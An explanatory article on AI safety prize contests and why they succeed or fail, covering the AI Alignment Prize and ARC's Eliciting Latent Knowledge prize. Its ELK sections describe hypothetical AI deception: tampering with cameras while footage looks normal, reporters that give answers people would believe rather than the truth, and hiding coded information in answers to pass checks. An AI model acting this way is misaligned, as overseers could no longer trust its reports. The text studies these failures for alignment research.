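# Why prize contests for AI safety ideas often fail, and what helps them succeed

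## What a prize contest is, and the claim that most of them fail

A prize contest is an open call for work in which the organiser pays only for the finished entries it judges best. Governments and wealthy patrons have run such contests for centuries. In 1714, for example, the British government offered a reward for a way of finding longitude at sea. Since 2017, funders and researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, have also run them. Many of these contests concern AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Entrants usually submit essays or research proposals, and occasionally programs. Many people who organised, entered or watched the contests were disappointed, and by 2025 the belief that contests generally fail was familiar enough that a new proposal included a response to it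 in its list of frequently asked questions.

### How a contest works

The organiser announces a question, rules, a deadline and a prize amount. Individuals or teams work at their own expense and submit entries. Judges read and rank the entries, the organiser pays the winners, and someone usually publishes the winning work.

Open Philanthropy (2023), a large funder of AI safety research, ran its AI Worldviews Contest along these lines. Its staff wanted arguments, objections or distinctions, new to them, about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. They launched the contest in March 2023 with two set questions, one on the probability that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) by January 2043. They offered $225,000 across six winning entries and closed the contest on 31 May. *Announcing the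 Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) made the results public on 29 September, after the winners had heard privately. It listed prizes of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000 and gave some caveats about the winning entries. Entrants had at most three months to write, and the organisers took another four to judge and publish.

Other ways of funding research start by choosing who will do it. An employer pays for a researcher's time and can redirect it from week to week. A grantmaker picks a person or group based on a plan and pays for the work whether or not anything comes of it. A contest organiser picks nobody in advance and pays for results. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) argues that this frees the funder from having to estimate what the research will cost or prescribe a method, since the innovators know more about both.

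Challenge Works is in the business of running prizes. Prizes look less attractive to entrants than to funders, because entrants take on the risk that funders avoid. Rethink Priorities, which reviewed the literature on prizes for Open Philanthropy, quotes the economic historian Zorina Khan, who found that competitors' spending exceeded the value of the award in almost all the historical competitions she studied. Entrants also run the risk that the organiser will judge in a way they did not expect, change the terms, or be unable to pay.

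A prize contest for AI safety ideas is usually an inducement prize, which the organiser announces in advance to get a stated piece of work done. A recognition prize, such as the Nobel, goes to work that already exists. Contests for ideas often mix the two. Open Philanthropy hoped its prize money would, among other things, encourage people to publish essays they had already begun for an earlier, defunct contest, so it was partly paying for work already done. A winner-take-all contest gives all the money to one entry, while other contests split it into several prizes and add honourable mentions, which are small payments to entries that fall short of a main prize.

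The usual advice is to choose a prize over a grant when the goal is clear but the path to it is unknown. Rethink Priorities found this rule repeated across the policy literature, along with a second rule that prizes suit work for which no adequate market exists. They had relatively low confidence in both because they could not establish how anyone had derived them. Still, the logic of the first rule is easy to see in the prize Raymond Orteig offered in 1919 for a non-stop flight between New York and Paris. He did not have to guess which pilot would manage it, and he did not need a panel of experts to judge whether someone had succeeded.

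AI safety meets only part of this description. Funders do not know who will have the next useful idea about alignment, and hardly anyone can sell such an idea, so an open call is reasonable on those grounds. But a good answer is much harder to recognise, because nobody can test a plan for surviving the arrival of AGI and the judges' opinion has to stand in for the test. That makes the result less certain for the organiser and increases the counterparty risk for the entrant.

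### Gebauer's proposal

Peter Gebauer, who answered the charge in 2025, manages research on technical AI governance at ERA in Cambridge and proposed his contest independently of ERA. In *Contest for Better AGI Safety Plans*, Gebauer (2025) argued that AGI might be only two to four years away and that existing plans for handling it lacked detail. He wanted entrants to write whole plans, supply missing parts, or look for weaknesses in others' published plans. He named Google's *A Technical Approach to AGI Safety and Security* and a governance research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as starting points. Entrants would have three months, with a deadline in late October and results about a month later.

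Gebauer answered the question "Don't contests generally fail?" by saying that contests are "generally high variance", meaning that most entries may be of little use, but the organiser gets a wide range of ideas, including some that would not have occurred to anyone on the staff. He gave two favourable examples, Open Philanthropy's contest and the 2022 Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize, which paid out $275,000 and which he thought was the most successful AI safety contest so far. He also said that earlier contests had been too short, too broad, and "too targeted at people who are relatively inexperienced".

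He gave no figures and named no contest that had failed. His closest thing to an example was a type of event, the weekend research sprint with small prizes for newcomers to AI safety. The three pitfalls are best read as the impression of a well-connected organiser. Others shared some of his doubts. In *Notes on how prizes may fail and how to reduce the risk of them failing*, Wildeford (2022) was sceptical that the many prizes then under way among effective altruists (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) would work well "without some particular effort". But he conceded that several seemed to be going pretty well.

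Gebauer's best-known remedies address the risk that people might not submit, rather than the pitfalls he describes. In his draft, these are prestigious judges, many smaller prizes, larger prizes overall and a commitment to diffusion (the spread of winning ideas to people who build or act on them). To prevent bad submissions, he proposed setting clear criteria, approaching experienced people directly, helping entrants find collaborators, and accepting several kinds of entry. He also expected senior researchers to be afraid of entering, so he suggested allowing anonymous submissions and publishing only the finalists' or winners' entries.

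Some of these points conflict. Accepting several kinds of entry makes a contest broader, and Gebauer's own draft question was very broad: if transformative AI arrives soon, how might the world navigate that and reach good outcomes? He also counted the discovery of new talent among the achievements of earlier contests, which is in tension with the complaint that they aimed at the inexperienced. Khan's history suggests one reason why experienced people might stay away whatever the organiser does. She found that where inventors could choose between a prize and a patent, those with commercially valuable ideas went to the market and the prize committees received the rest. Established AI safety researchers have salaries and grants to turn to, so a similar sorting could well occur among them, though Khan's evidence is about inventors and doesn't directly support that.

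Gebauer drew up three budgets. The smallest, at $50,000 to $75,000, allowed $15,000 to $25,000 for prizes, including $10,000 to $14,000 for the winner and ten honourable mentions of $500 each. The middle one, at about $100,000, doubled the prize money and added fees for the judges. The largest, at about $250,000, allowed $60,000 to $100,000 for prizes and $30,000 to $50,000 for publicising the winning proposals, compared with $5,000 to $10,000 for publicity in the smallest. Even the largest of these prize funds is well under half of what the Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize paid, so "larger prizes overall" must mean larger than those of a weekend sprint.

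Gebauer does not seem to have received the money. He posted his request on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly, and reported that he had raised nothing in the previous twelve months. His profile there lists the contest as his only project and shows a balance of zero with no pending offers. A zero balance does not prove that no donor ever paid, but there is also no public sign of a call for entries or a list of winners, so the contest probably never took place. Nobody has therefore tried his remedies together, and the evidence for and against them has to come from other people's contests.

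### What failure can mean

People who call a contest a failure may mean different things, and a contest can fail in one sense while doing well in another.

The simplest complaint is that few people entered. Anyone can check this if the organiser publishes the number of entries. But a high number is weak evidence of success, since a hundred poor essays take longer to judge than ten and may contain nothing better.

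A second complaint is that the best entry was weak. For a funder looking for ideas, the quality of the best entry matters far more than the average. If contests are high variance, as Gebauer holds, most entries to a successful contest will disappoint the people who read them, and a judge who has just read them all may call the contest a failure even though one entry changed the organiser's mind. The best entry's quality is hard to establish because the organisers usually judge the winners themselves, and they have an interest in finding that they spent the money well.

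A prize can also fail by producing no counterfactual work, meaning work that would otherwise have been done much later or not at all. Even a brilliant winning essay doesn't count in the contest's favor if its author was going to publish it anyway. Gebauer worried that the contest could even delay useful work, if people held it back until the contest opened. His remedy was to make recently published work eligible, which removes the reason to wait but spends part of the prize money on work that already exists. Counterfactual effects are hard to establish even for famous prizes. Rethink Priorities found only one study that tried to measure a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation itself, and it covered English agricultural competitions between 1839 and 1939.

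Some organisers care more about finding new people than about the entries themselves. For them, a contest fails if it finds nobody previously unknown to the field who goes on to contribute to it. Gebauer credited the Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize with drawing attention to James Lucassen and Oam Patel, and Open Philanthropy's contest with drawing attention to Quintin Pope. This kind of success takes years to show, and a contest for beginners may achieve it even if experts would find none of the winning entries worth reading.

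Last, a contest may achieve something but take more money and time than it was worth. Besides the prize money, it needs many hours of judging. Gebauer assumed 100 entries, with three reviewers spending half an hour on each at the screening stage, for a total of 150 hours. For the main judging, he allowed three to five people 45 minutes per entry, which adds 225 to 375 hours if they read everything. He valued that time at $50 an hour, which looks low for the respected senior researchers he hoped to recruit, who would otherwise be doing research. Losing entrants also put in unpaid hours, which Khan regards as a net loss to society. Rethink Priorities was not convinced, because losing entrants also learn things and can sometimes use their work elsewhere. Their argument applies fairly well to alignment essays, which losing authors can post online after the results.

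### How often inducement prizes reach their aim

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of AI safety contests and their results. The closest thing is AI Impacts' *Outcomes of inducement prizes* (2022), a list of older, mostly technological prizes compiled by Elizabeth Santos with help from Rick Korzekwa. It covers prizes for well-specified goals that people reach mainly through intellectual or technological progress, where the sponsor announced the prize and a definite amount before anyone reached the goal.

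| Prize | Years | Amount (millions of 2022 dollars) | Outcome as of August 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude Prize | 1714–1735 | 5.72 | Awarded |
| Daily Mail prizes (aviation) | 1906–1930 | 0.015–1.5 | "Other" |
| Orteig Prize (aviation) | 1919–1927 | 0.44 | Awarded |
| Kremer Prize (aviation) | 1959–1977 | 0.52 | Awarded |
| XPrize (six prizes) | 1996–2025 | 5–100 | One awarded, five ongoing |
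| Millennium Problems (seven, mathematics) | 2000–2010 | 1 each | One awarded, six ongoing |
| DARPA Grand Challenge (autonomous vehicles) | 2004–2005 | 3.10 | Awarded |
| NASA Green Flight Challenge | 2009–2011 | 1.80 | Awarded |

Excluding the Daily Mail's prizes, the list has 18 prizes, of which seven had been awarded and eleven were still open. It lists none as closed without a winner. This is only weak evidence against the idea that prizes generally fail. Santos and Korzekwa spent 10 to 12 hours on the research and marked the project as incomplete. They recorded the prizes they could find, and a prize won in front of a crowd is much easier to find a century later than one that lapsed.

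Khan studied the records of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century prize-giving institutions and reached nearly the opposite result. According to Rethink Priorities' summary of her work, the institutions never awarded most of the prizes they offered. Their judges' decisions were often inconsistent and unexplained, and most organisations that specialised in prizes for industrial innovation eventually grew disillusioned with them. She also thinks that modern debates rely too heavily on a few celebrated cases, such as the Longitude Prize. Her sample is better for estimating how often prizes fail because it includes the forgotten ones, although Rethink Priorities had only medium confidence in a conclusion that rests largely on one scholar's research.

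Neither body of evidence applies easily to contests for ideas. The prizes in the AI Impacts list were for reaching a set goal, and a sponsor could wait a long time for someone to reach it, as with the Kremer Prize, which took 18 years. Most AI safety contests have no such goal and a deadline a few months away. An organiser who promises money for the best essays will nearly always pay out, even if all of them are weak, so we could learn almost nothing about the essays' quality from the share of contests that paid out, which is what AI Impacts recorded.

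## The AI Alignment Prize, 2017 to 2019

In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger, and Vladimir Slepnev, a regular writer on the forum LessWrong, offered $5,000 for new ideas about AI alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, funded the prize and had the final say in the judging. They ran it four times in fourteen months with almost the same question each time, and the number of entries fell from about 40 to 10. After they ended it, winners, entrants and people who had decided not to enter argued about what had gone wrong.

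### Four rounds

Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) launched the prize without the backing of any organisation. In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, they asked for work containing novel ideas and first published online between 3 November and 31 December. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic, and of any length, but had to deal with future AI smarter than people rather than the dangers of existing machine learning systems. They planned to judge subjectively, divide the money among one to five winners, and comment on early entries where they could so that authors could improve them.

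Some readers foresaw problems. One could not tell what kind of writing the organisers wanted, and had at first missed the link to Christiano's list of topics. The same reader wondered what chance amateurs would have against professionals. A professional alignment researcher offered to stay out to leave room for newcomers, but was told "We certainly don't want to exclude experts!" Another reader noticed that late entrants could learn from early ones, which gave anyone who wanted to win a reason to withhold ideas until the deadline.

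None of this seems to have hurt the first round. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) called the prize a success in *Announcement*. They received over 40 entries, which were more numerous and better than they had hoped. They tripled the prize money to $15,000 and split it among six people. Scott Garrabrant of MIRI won $5,000 for *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a post that classifies the ways things go wrong when someone optimises a proxy instead of the actual goal. The other five received $2,000 each.

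Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported 37 entries for the second round and again paid more than they had planned. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won the $5,000 first prize for a long paper on the ways a reinforcement learner (a system that learns by trying to increase a reward signal) can end up misaligned. Participation dropped in the third round, when Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) received entries from only 12 participants. They paid $7,500 to Vanessa Kosoy for an essay explaining her research agenda and the reasons for it, and $2,500 to Alexander Turner for two posts on keeping an AI from causing harmful side effects. The organisers suspected that two and a half months had been too short, so they kept the fourth round open for five and a half.

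This round drew 10 entries. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave $7,500 to Turner for further work on side effects, another $7,500 to Abram Demski and Garrabrant for the series of posts *Embedded Agency*, and $2,500 each to Ryan Carey and Wei Dai. They reported these awards in *Announcement*, where they also wrote that participation had slowed from round to round and that the prize was not worth continuing in its current form.

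| Round | Open | Entries | Prizes | Promised | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November – 31 December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 | 15 January – 1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | at least $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 3 | 15 April – 30 June 2018 | from 12 participants | 2 | at least $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 4 | 15 July – 31 December 2018 | 10 | 4 | at least $10,000 | $20,000 |

The prize paid out $60,000. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a short history on the forum's wiki, has given the total as $50,000, but its figures for the four rounds add up to $60,000. Fourteen people shared the 17 prizes. Garrabrant and Kosoy each had a part in three, and Turner won two.

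The drop between the second and third rounds may be less steep than it looks. The organisers counted entries in the first two rounds and participants in the third, and until the fourth round one person could submit several pieces. Garrabrant put forward four posts in the second round and asked the judges to pick. If the organisers counted any one person's pieces as separate entries, fewer than 37 people entered that round. Still, the organisers themselves saw a real decline. The last two rounds are comparable because the fourth allowed only one entry per person. The third drew 12 people and the fourth drew 10, although the fourth ran more than twice as long.

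The fourth round had the fewest entries, but they do not seem to have been weaker. The organisers had promised at least $10,000 and chose to pay $20,000, the most they paid in any round. This suggests they judged the round to be one of the strongest, even though it led them to end the prize.

### Why people stopped entering

Slepnev's first explanation, in the discussion below the closing notice, was that the first couple of rounds had attracted many people because the prize was new, and that once the novelty wore off, the organisers had no good ideas for making it grow.

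One entrant gave a different explanation, that the winners had discouraged everyone else. The entrant said that about 30 people who would not otherwise have attempted alignment research tried it for the first round, then saw winning entries more polished than anything they could hope to produce. The entrant felt the same way in the second round and would probably have given up if the prize had been the only motive.

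The timing of the drop in entries fits discouragement slightly better than fading novelty. The organisers named the first six winners on the day the second round opened. Two of them had no affiliation with a research organisation, and entries barely fell in that round. The second set of winners was more intimidating. The top prize went to two academics, one of them also at DeepMind, and the only unaffiliated winner took the smallest prize, $1,000. Entries collapsed in the next round. But this pattern rests on only four entry counts, one of which may not be comparable with the others, and both explanations could be true.

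Slepnev also thought the prize was too small. He did not believe anyone would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. A member of the LessWrong team who had not entered estimated that an entry with a real chance of winning would take about a month, and the third round paid roughly $830 per participant. But Slepnev did not want to raise the sum, because he expected ten times the money to attract mostly bad entries. One reader disagreed and said nobody had tried hard enough with larger prizes. If prizes paid out regularly, and enough in total for a productive researcher to live on, people might start to treat them as a career. No one in the discussion could point to an example either way.

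Slepnev thought the main thing the prize lacked was prestige, which is hard to offer "unless you have a stash of it somewhere". When Everitt thanked Mowshowitz and Slepnev for the second round's first prize, he agreed with an earlier winner that recognition was more important than the money. The organisers were careful with the little prestige they had. When a reader asked Mowshowitz and colleagues for links to all the first-round entries, they replied that much of the prize's value came from publicising only the winners. The prize did have some prestige by the end. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley announced on its website that its former intern Turner had won (CHAI, 2019).

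Slepnev feared a spiral in which fewer entries made the prize less prestigious, and less prestige brought fewer entries. A reader countered that each entrant's odds improve as the field shrinks, which should draw people back until the number settles somewhere above zero. The fourth round was a small test of this, because it was public that only 12 people had entered the third. Entries fell only slightly, to ten. Another participant in the discussion thought the last two rounds looked like a reasonable steady state for a prize of that size and standing.

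The prize also took up the organisers' time. A reader asked whether some other use of the money would be clearly better, and a reply, apparently from one of the three organisers, was that the prize was still a good way to spend money and that "the main cost is time". Someone asked whether this meant the judges' time or the participants', and got no answer. LessWrong's history takes this to mean the organisers' time. If that is right, the prize used more resources than its budget showed, because the organisers read and commented on dozens of entries as well as choosing the winners.

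The reason for stopping was simpler than any of these theories. The reader who expected the numbers to settle objected that four rounds were too few to extrapolate from, and that the organisers could have continued until a round produced nothing worth a prize. Slepnev replied under the closing notice that he had suggested ending the prize and the others had agreed. His main reason was that it is "not fun to work on a project without growth", even for an important cause, and he had no good ideas for making it grow. That was a good reason for him to stop, but it has almost no bearing on whether someone else should have taken over the prize.

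### Work that would have happened anyway

The most serious criticism of the prize was that it produced little work that would not have happened anyway. A reader first raised this in April 2018, just after Mowshowitz and Slepnev posted the round's results. Everitt and Hutter's paper was 67 pages long, so the reader thought it had obviously been under way before the round began, and saw no point in rewarding it if the aim was to stimulate additional work.

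The reply must be Christiano's, judging by its content. He wanted a world in which people who do high-quality alignment work have plenty of money. He argued that refusing to pay for work already in progress would "save" money only in the sense that he would have it instead of a researcher. He also thought such a rule would have ugly effects, because every winner would need to make it look plausible that the prize had made the difference, and it would become very hard to find out whether it had. Another reader pointed out that if the prize was meant to raise the standing of safety research, the winners' motives did not matter, so long as people trusted the judges to pick the most useful work. One of the organisers asked how a rule against work in progress might be phrased. The critic did not want a written rule, saying people would game it.

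For the third round, the organisers accepted anything posted since 1 January 2018, although they did not start taking entries until mid-April. An author could therefore win with a piece finished months before entries opened, which partly turned the contest from an inducement prize into a recognition prize.

By January 2019, the criticism had also become an explanation for the lack of entries. One reader told Mowshowitz and Slepnev that submitting no longer felt worthwhile because the winners were mostly established people who would have done the work anyway. After the first round, the prize had started to look like money for the best recent alignment writing, and this reader had forgotten about it until the closing notice. At least one other person shared that impression. The LessWrong team member went through the list of awards and could not find a winner with a full-time project outside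 alignment. All of them either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention.

Turner corrected this. During the third round he was researching computational molecule design and finishing his coursework, and he worked out his winning idea on walks, in the shower and in dull classes, for perhaps five to ten hours a week. The second of his two posts took about 13 hours, much of it on a single flight. His case answers the complaint about who won, since it shows that a newcomer could win in his spare time. But it strengthens the complaint about what the money bought, because Turner had developed the idea for his application to CHAI and then extended it as his final project in a statistics course, so most of the work would have existed without the prize.

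A defender of the prize granted that paying top researchers for work they would have done anyway is, taken alone, "burning cash", but said the purpose was to change what people expect, which takes longer. If a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, they will naturally win the early rounds until other capable people notice that the money is dependable and spend months catching up. This could well take more than a year. Expecting important new work from unknown people within six months would mean believing both that alignment is fairly easy and that many people can make progress on it, and the defender saw no good reason to believe either. On this argument, an organiser should promise in advance to keep awarding prizes for a long time, which is expensive "in terms of both money and trust".

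Mowshowitz and Slepnev never made such a promise. Each announcement committed them to at most one more round, so nobody planning in early 2018 could count on a prize a year later. When the prize ended, two people told them they had hoped to enter a future round. One had a submission that had missed the last deadline, and the other expected to have more worth writing up later in a PhD. There were only two of them, but they were the kind of people the defender had in mind.

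Two entrants credited the prize with getting their work written. Garrabrant told Mowshowitz and colleagues that *Goodhart Taxonomy* had sat in his drafts folder for months, a fifth written, and that he probably would not have finished it without the prize. He said that finishing it got him started writing publicly and led to his later posts. A reader soon worked with him to turn part of the post into a formal paper. Kosoy said that she usually avoids publishing anything without substantial theorems, and that without the prize she would probably have written her third-round essay much later or not at all.

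Both accounts come from winners recalling their own motives, and Kosoy herself said hers was one anecdote. Another reader considered writing more for the prize but did not. Still, the two accounts agree that the prize got Garrabrant and Kosoy, who were both already at MIRI, to write down ideas they already had for other people to read. That is worth paying for in a field where much of the thinking stays in private drafts, but it falls short of bringing new researchers into alignment.

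### Proposals for a better prize

After reading Turner's account and others like it, Slepnev concluded in the same discussion that money would do more good helping new people get started than rewarding the best work. He thought this shouldn't be a competition, because beginners need "gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes", and suggested something like a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. A participant warned that one person's experience might not be representative and proposed surveying the applicants. A survey would have been the obvious way to find out why some 30 people had not come back, but there's no sign that anyone carried it out.

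Several people objected to the subsidy because the field was already short of mentors. One argued that money would not help much, since mentoring takes senior researchers' time away from research or assessing grants. Kosoy then offered to mentor for about four hours a week and asked how she could let the right people know, so at least some of the shortage came from a lack of introductions.

Wei Dai, one of the last winners, suggested keeping the competition but splitting it in two. One prize would aim to raise the field's prestige, and would be modeled on famous prizes elsewhere in science. The other would fund people who could not get money by the usual routes. It would have no rounds. The judges would pay as soon as an entry or nomination passed their quality threshold, and would subtract any salary, grants or other prizes the author had already received for the same work.

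That subtraction is a good way to handle the dispute over counterfactual work, because a salary is much easier to check than a motive. But the second prize would have paid little or nothing to Garrabrant and Kosoy, the two winners who said the prize had made a difference to what they wrote, because both worked for a research institute. Wei Dai could reply that the first prize was there for people like them, and given what Everitt said about recognition, it might have been enough.

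Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize and asked people to pester him if he had not done so within a month, which they did repeatedly. One reader complained that all three organisers had engaged rather little with questions about how to fund alignment research better. Later, someone who had found nothing in Mowshowitz's posts since January asked whether the piece had ever come out, but no one replied. The write-up probably never appeared, because LessWrong's history, which its editors were still revising in 2022, cites only the closing notice and the comments below it for the organisers' reflections.

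## The Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize, 2022

Three years after the AI Alignment Prize ended, Paul Christiano, who had funded it, held another contest through the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a new organisation he ran. Its two researchers were Christiano and Mark Xu. The earlier prize had been open to almost any good work on alignment, but ARC set a single problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and published its reasons for thinking that every solution it knew of would fail. It received 197 proposals in about six weeks and paid out $274,000.

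### The problem

ELK is the problem of training an AI model to answer honestly about what it knows when a false answer would look just as good to the people checking. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explained it with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, in which an AI protects a diamond. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage people like best. Many of these actions are too complicated for the owner to follow, and some might tamper with the camera or swap the diamond for a fake while the footage still looks perfect.

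To predict what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Those calculations therefore contain information the owner doesn't have. The owner wants to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer based on that information.

The obvious method is to add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. People can train it on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in the hard ones. But two different reporters would do equally well in training. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into terms a person understands. The "human simulator" answers with whatever a person watching the footage would believe. The two agree in every case that people can check, and differ only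 when the diamond is gone and the footage looks fine, which is the case the owner cares about. If the people supplying the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator scores better than the direct translator because it copies those mistakes.

The same thing could happen with an ordinary chatbot. The July 2022 Astral Codex Ten blog post *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical superintelligent language model that has learned to give whatever answer its questioner is most likely to believe. The model delights its questioner by blaming all problems on the questioner's outgroup.

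### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues described their research on ELK as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world where it might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how people interpret what they see. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker looks for a dishonest reporter that the same training could produce instead. If the breaker finds one, the builder needs a better strategy or an argument that the breaker's case could not arise.

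In the first round, the builder proposes the obvious method, training on easy questions. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of linked variables in which fixing some changes the probabilities of the rest. The two networks divide up the world differently. The predictor's may have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person's has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". An honest reporter would search the points for the diamond and convert the result into the person's terms. A dishonest one would copy only the footage and the actions into the person's network and let that network fill in everything else. Both reporters fit the training data perfectly, so the builder loses the round.

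A strategy is defeated by a single consistent case in which it fails, however unlikely that case is. One entrant later objected that ranking proposals by how much they reduce the chance of a misaligned AI would be more natural, and found ARC's reasons for working on the worst case unconvincing. Christiano and colleagues argued that simple, extreme cases are easy to reason about, which speeds up the work, and that it would be strange if a method that failed on a tidy Bayes net worked on a real, messier AI. The entrant has a point about research priorities, since a method that usually works could be very valuable. But the strict standard suits a contest, because a judge can often explain a flaw in a particular strategy in a few paragraphs.

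### The rules

ARC published the rules in January 2022 in *Prizes for ELK proposals*. Entrants had to describe a training strategy that survived every counterexample ARC had listed, but they did not have to solve ELK. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if ARC needed a new counterexample to break it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a strategy that ARC had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC offered sums in between for promising ideas it had already considered, and for entries that came with a new counterexample or clarified the problem in some other way.

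The counterexamples could be reduced to nine properties that the imaginary world might have. For example, translating honestly between the predictor's network and the person's could be arbitrarily complicated, while simulating the person took little computation. This ruled out any strategy that just rewarded the simplest or fastest reporter. Tampering could also connect the camera and controls to a simulation so convincing that nothing anyone did later would reveal the tampering. A new strategy had to work in a world with all nine properties, or its author had to show that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other.

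The list grew during the contest. When several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could post the idea in the comments with a counterexample, which every later entry had to address. An idea could therefore lose its value while its author waited, whereas entrants to the AI Alignment Prize had a reason to wait until the deadline to submit.

ARC also reduced the risk that an entrant would spend weeks on something the judges did not want. It invited basic questions and promised to try to tell anyone who emailed a rough outline whether they were on track. ARC gave four people a total of $11,000 for ideas they had suggested before the contest. One of them, David Dalrymple, said in the discussion under *ELK First Round Contest Winners* that part of his award had gone to Scott Viteri, whose comment had prompted the idea.

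ARC at first planned to judge entries until the end of January, but said it might stop earlier or later depending on how many arrived. One reader replied that this uncertainty made them much more hesitant to try, since they could put in a lot of time and then find the contest over. ARC later set a deadline of 15 February.

### A winning proposal and its counterexample

Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest prize anyone received. In *ELK prize results*, ARC credited him with one strategy, which was to require the reporter's answers to be continuous, meaning that a small change in the world should change them only a little.

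Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond behind a screen that shows the camera a film of the untouched room. The footage looks normal only if the screen goes up between two frames. In a series of attempts, the screen takes one second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until on the tenth attempt it is too fast for the camera. The time it takes differs by about two thousandths of a second between the ninth and tenth attempts, and the robber takes the diamond in both.

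The direct translator gives almost the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts. A person watching the ninth would see the screen and conclude that the diamond had gone, while a person watching the tenth would see nothing wrong. The human simulator's answer therefore changes from "gone" to "safe", although hardly anything has changed in the room.

Marks's strategy uses this jump to tell the two reporters apart. The trainer takes pairs of cases in which the predictor's internal states are very close and penalises the reporter when its answers are far apart. The penalty can focus on questions whose answers should vary smoothly, such as the positions of objects. If the human simulator jumps more often than the honest direct translator, training should favour the direct translator.

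ARC countered this by questioning whether similar internal states must describe similar worlds. The predictor might store what it knows as a set of sentences. Inserting "not" into one of them barely changes the stored text but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers have to change abruptly. The human simulator may well be smoother, in which case the penalty pushes training towards dishonesty.

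The natural fix is to force the predictor to store its knowledge more smoothly, for example in a form where gradual changes in its internal state produce gradual changes in the footage. ARC was not sure that such a form exists in general. Even where it does, small changes in the world can have large effects. A slight change in a ball's momentum can put the ball in a completely different place a few seconds later. ARC had not found any definition of continuity under which the direct translator was reliably smoother than the human simulator.

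Marks's proposal therefore did not solve ELK, but it met the conditions for a prize. Nothing on the existing list defeated it, so ARC had to suppose something new about how the predictor stores information.

The same results post describes a weaker idea, which was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Some entrants suggested this because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, while the direct translator's answer depends on what really happened. But a dishonest reporter can vary its answers a great deal without being any more honest, by treating the predictor's internal state as a random number and using it to pick one of the stories a person might believe. ARC had already listed that counterexample, so it gave the best proposals of this kind honourable mentions of $1,000.

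### The results

ARC judged the contest in two rounds. In the first, it evaluated the 30 proposals it had received from 25 people before 14 January. In *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, ARC announced $70,000 in prizes for eight people, but its list has only seven different names because Jacob Hilton appears twice. Marks won $20,000, and the other awards were $5,000 or $10,000 each. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

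ARC had received 197 proposals by the deadline. Nobody won the $50,000, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions. More than a quarter of the proposals received a prize or an honourable mention.

ARC grouped the winners by strategy and gave a counterexample to each strategy. In the table, each team counts as one winner, and Karnofsky appears twice because he had proposals of two kinds.

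| Strategy | Winners named | How a dishonest reporter can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that are useful to a second AI | 16 | It hides a code for the second AI in its answers |
| Penalise using too many parts of the predictor | 6 | Guessing a person's belief can take fewer parts than finding the truth |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | 3 | A predictor starts to work in a new way, and simulating a person is the easier way to cover it |
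| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | 2 | The best compression may keep only what a person would believe |
| Require continuous answers | 1 | The predictor's internal state may not be continuous |
| Change the predictor's state through the reporter and check that the new answers make sense | 1 | It detects the change and simulates a person reasoning about the altered story |

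Over half of these winners had the same basic idea. Honest answers contain useful information, so the trainer could reward the reporter whenever its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. The simplest way for the reporter to cheat is to encode the information in its choice of words. ARC thought that this would nearly always be possible and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that this trick defeated. The prizewinners had blocked the trick, for instance by allowing only a few possible answers and checking that they were consistent. To break these versions, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in claims that the footage could not confirm or rule out. In one extreme example, the reporter could make up anything about what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

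Even with a published list of counterexamples, the judges still had to make hard decisions. One counterexample to the second strategy in the table had exactly the same structure as one in ARC's original report but was technically different, and ARC was unsure whether a proposal with that flaw deserved a prize. Most such proposals had other features that needed a more complicated answer. ARC admitted to applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and to making "plenty of mistakes", which it had no time to correct. It also warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. An entrant with a borderline idea still faced some counterparty risk, though much less than in a contest where the judges pick the essays they like.

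### Finding people to hire

The contest was partly a way to recruit researchers. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, posted on 5 January 2022, Karnofsky encouraged people to enter and wrote that the contest existed "mostly to find potential researcher hires for ARC". In *ARC's first technical report*, the post releasing its report, ARC had already advertised that it was hiring. It had also invited questions, however basic, throughout December. In the contest rules, ARC said a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and that it was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to it.

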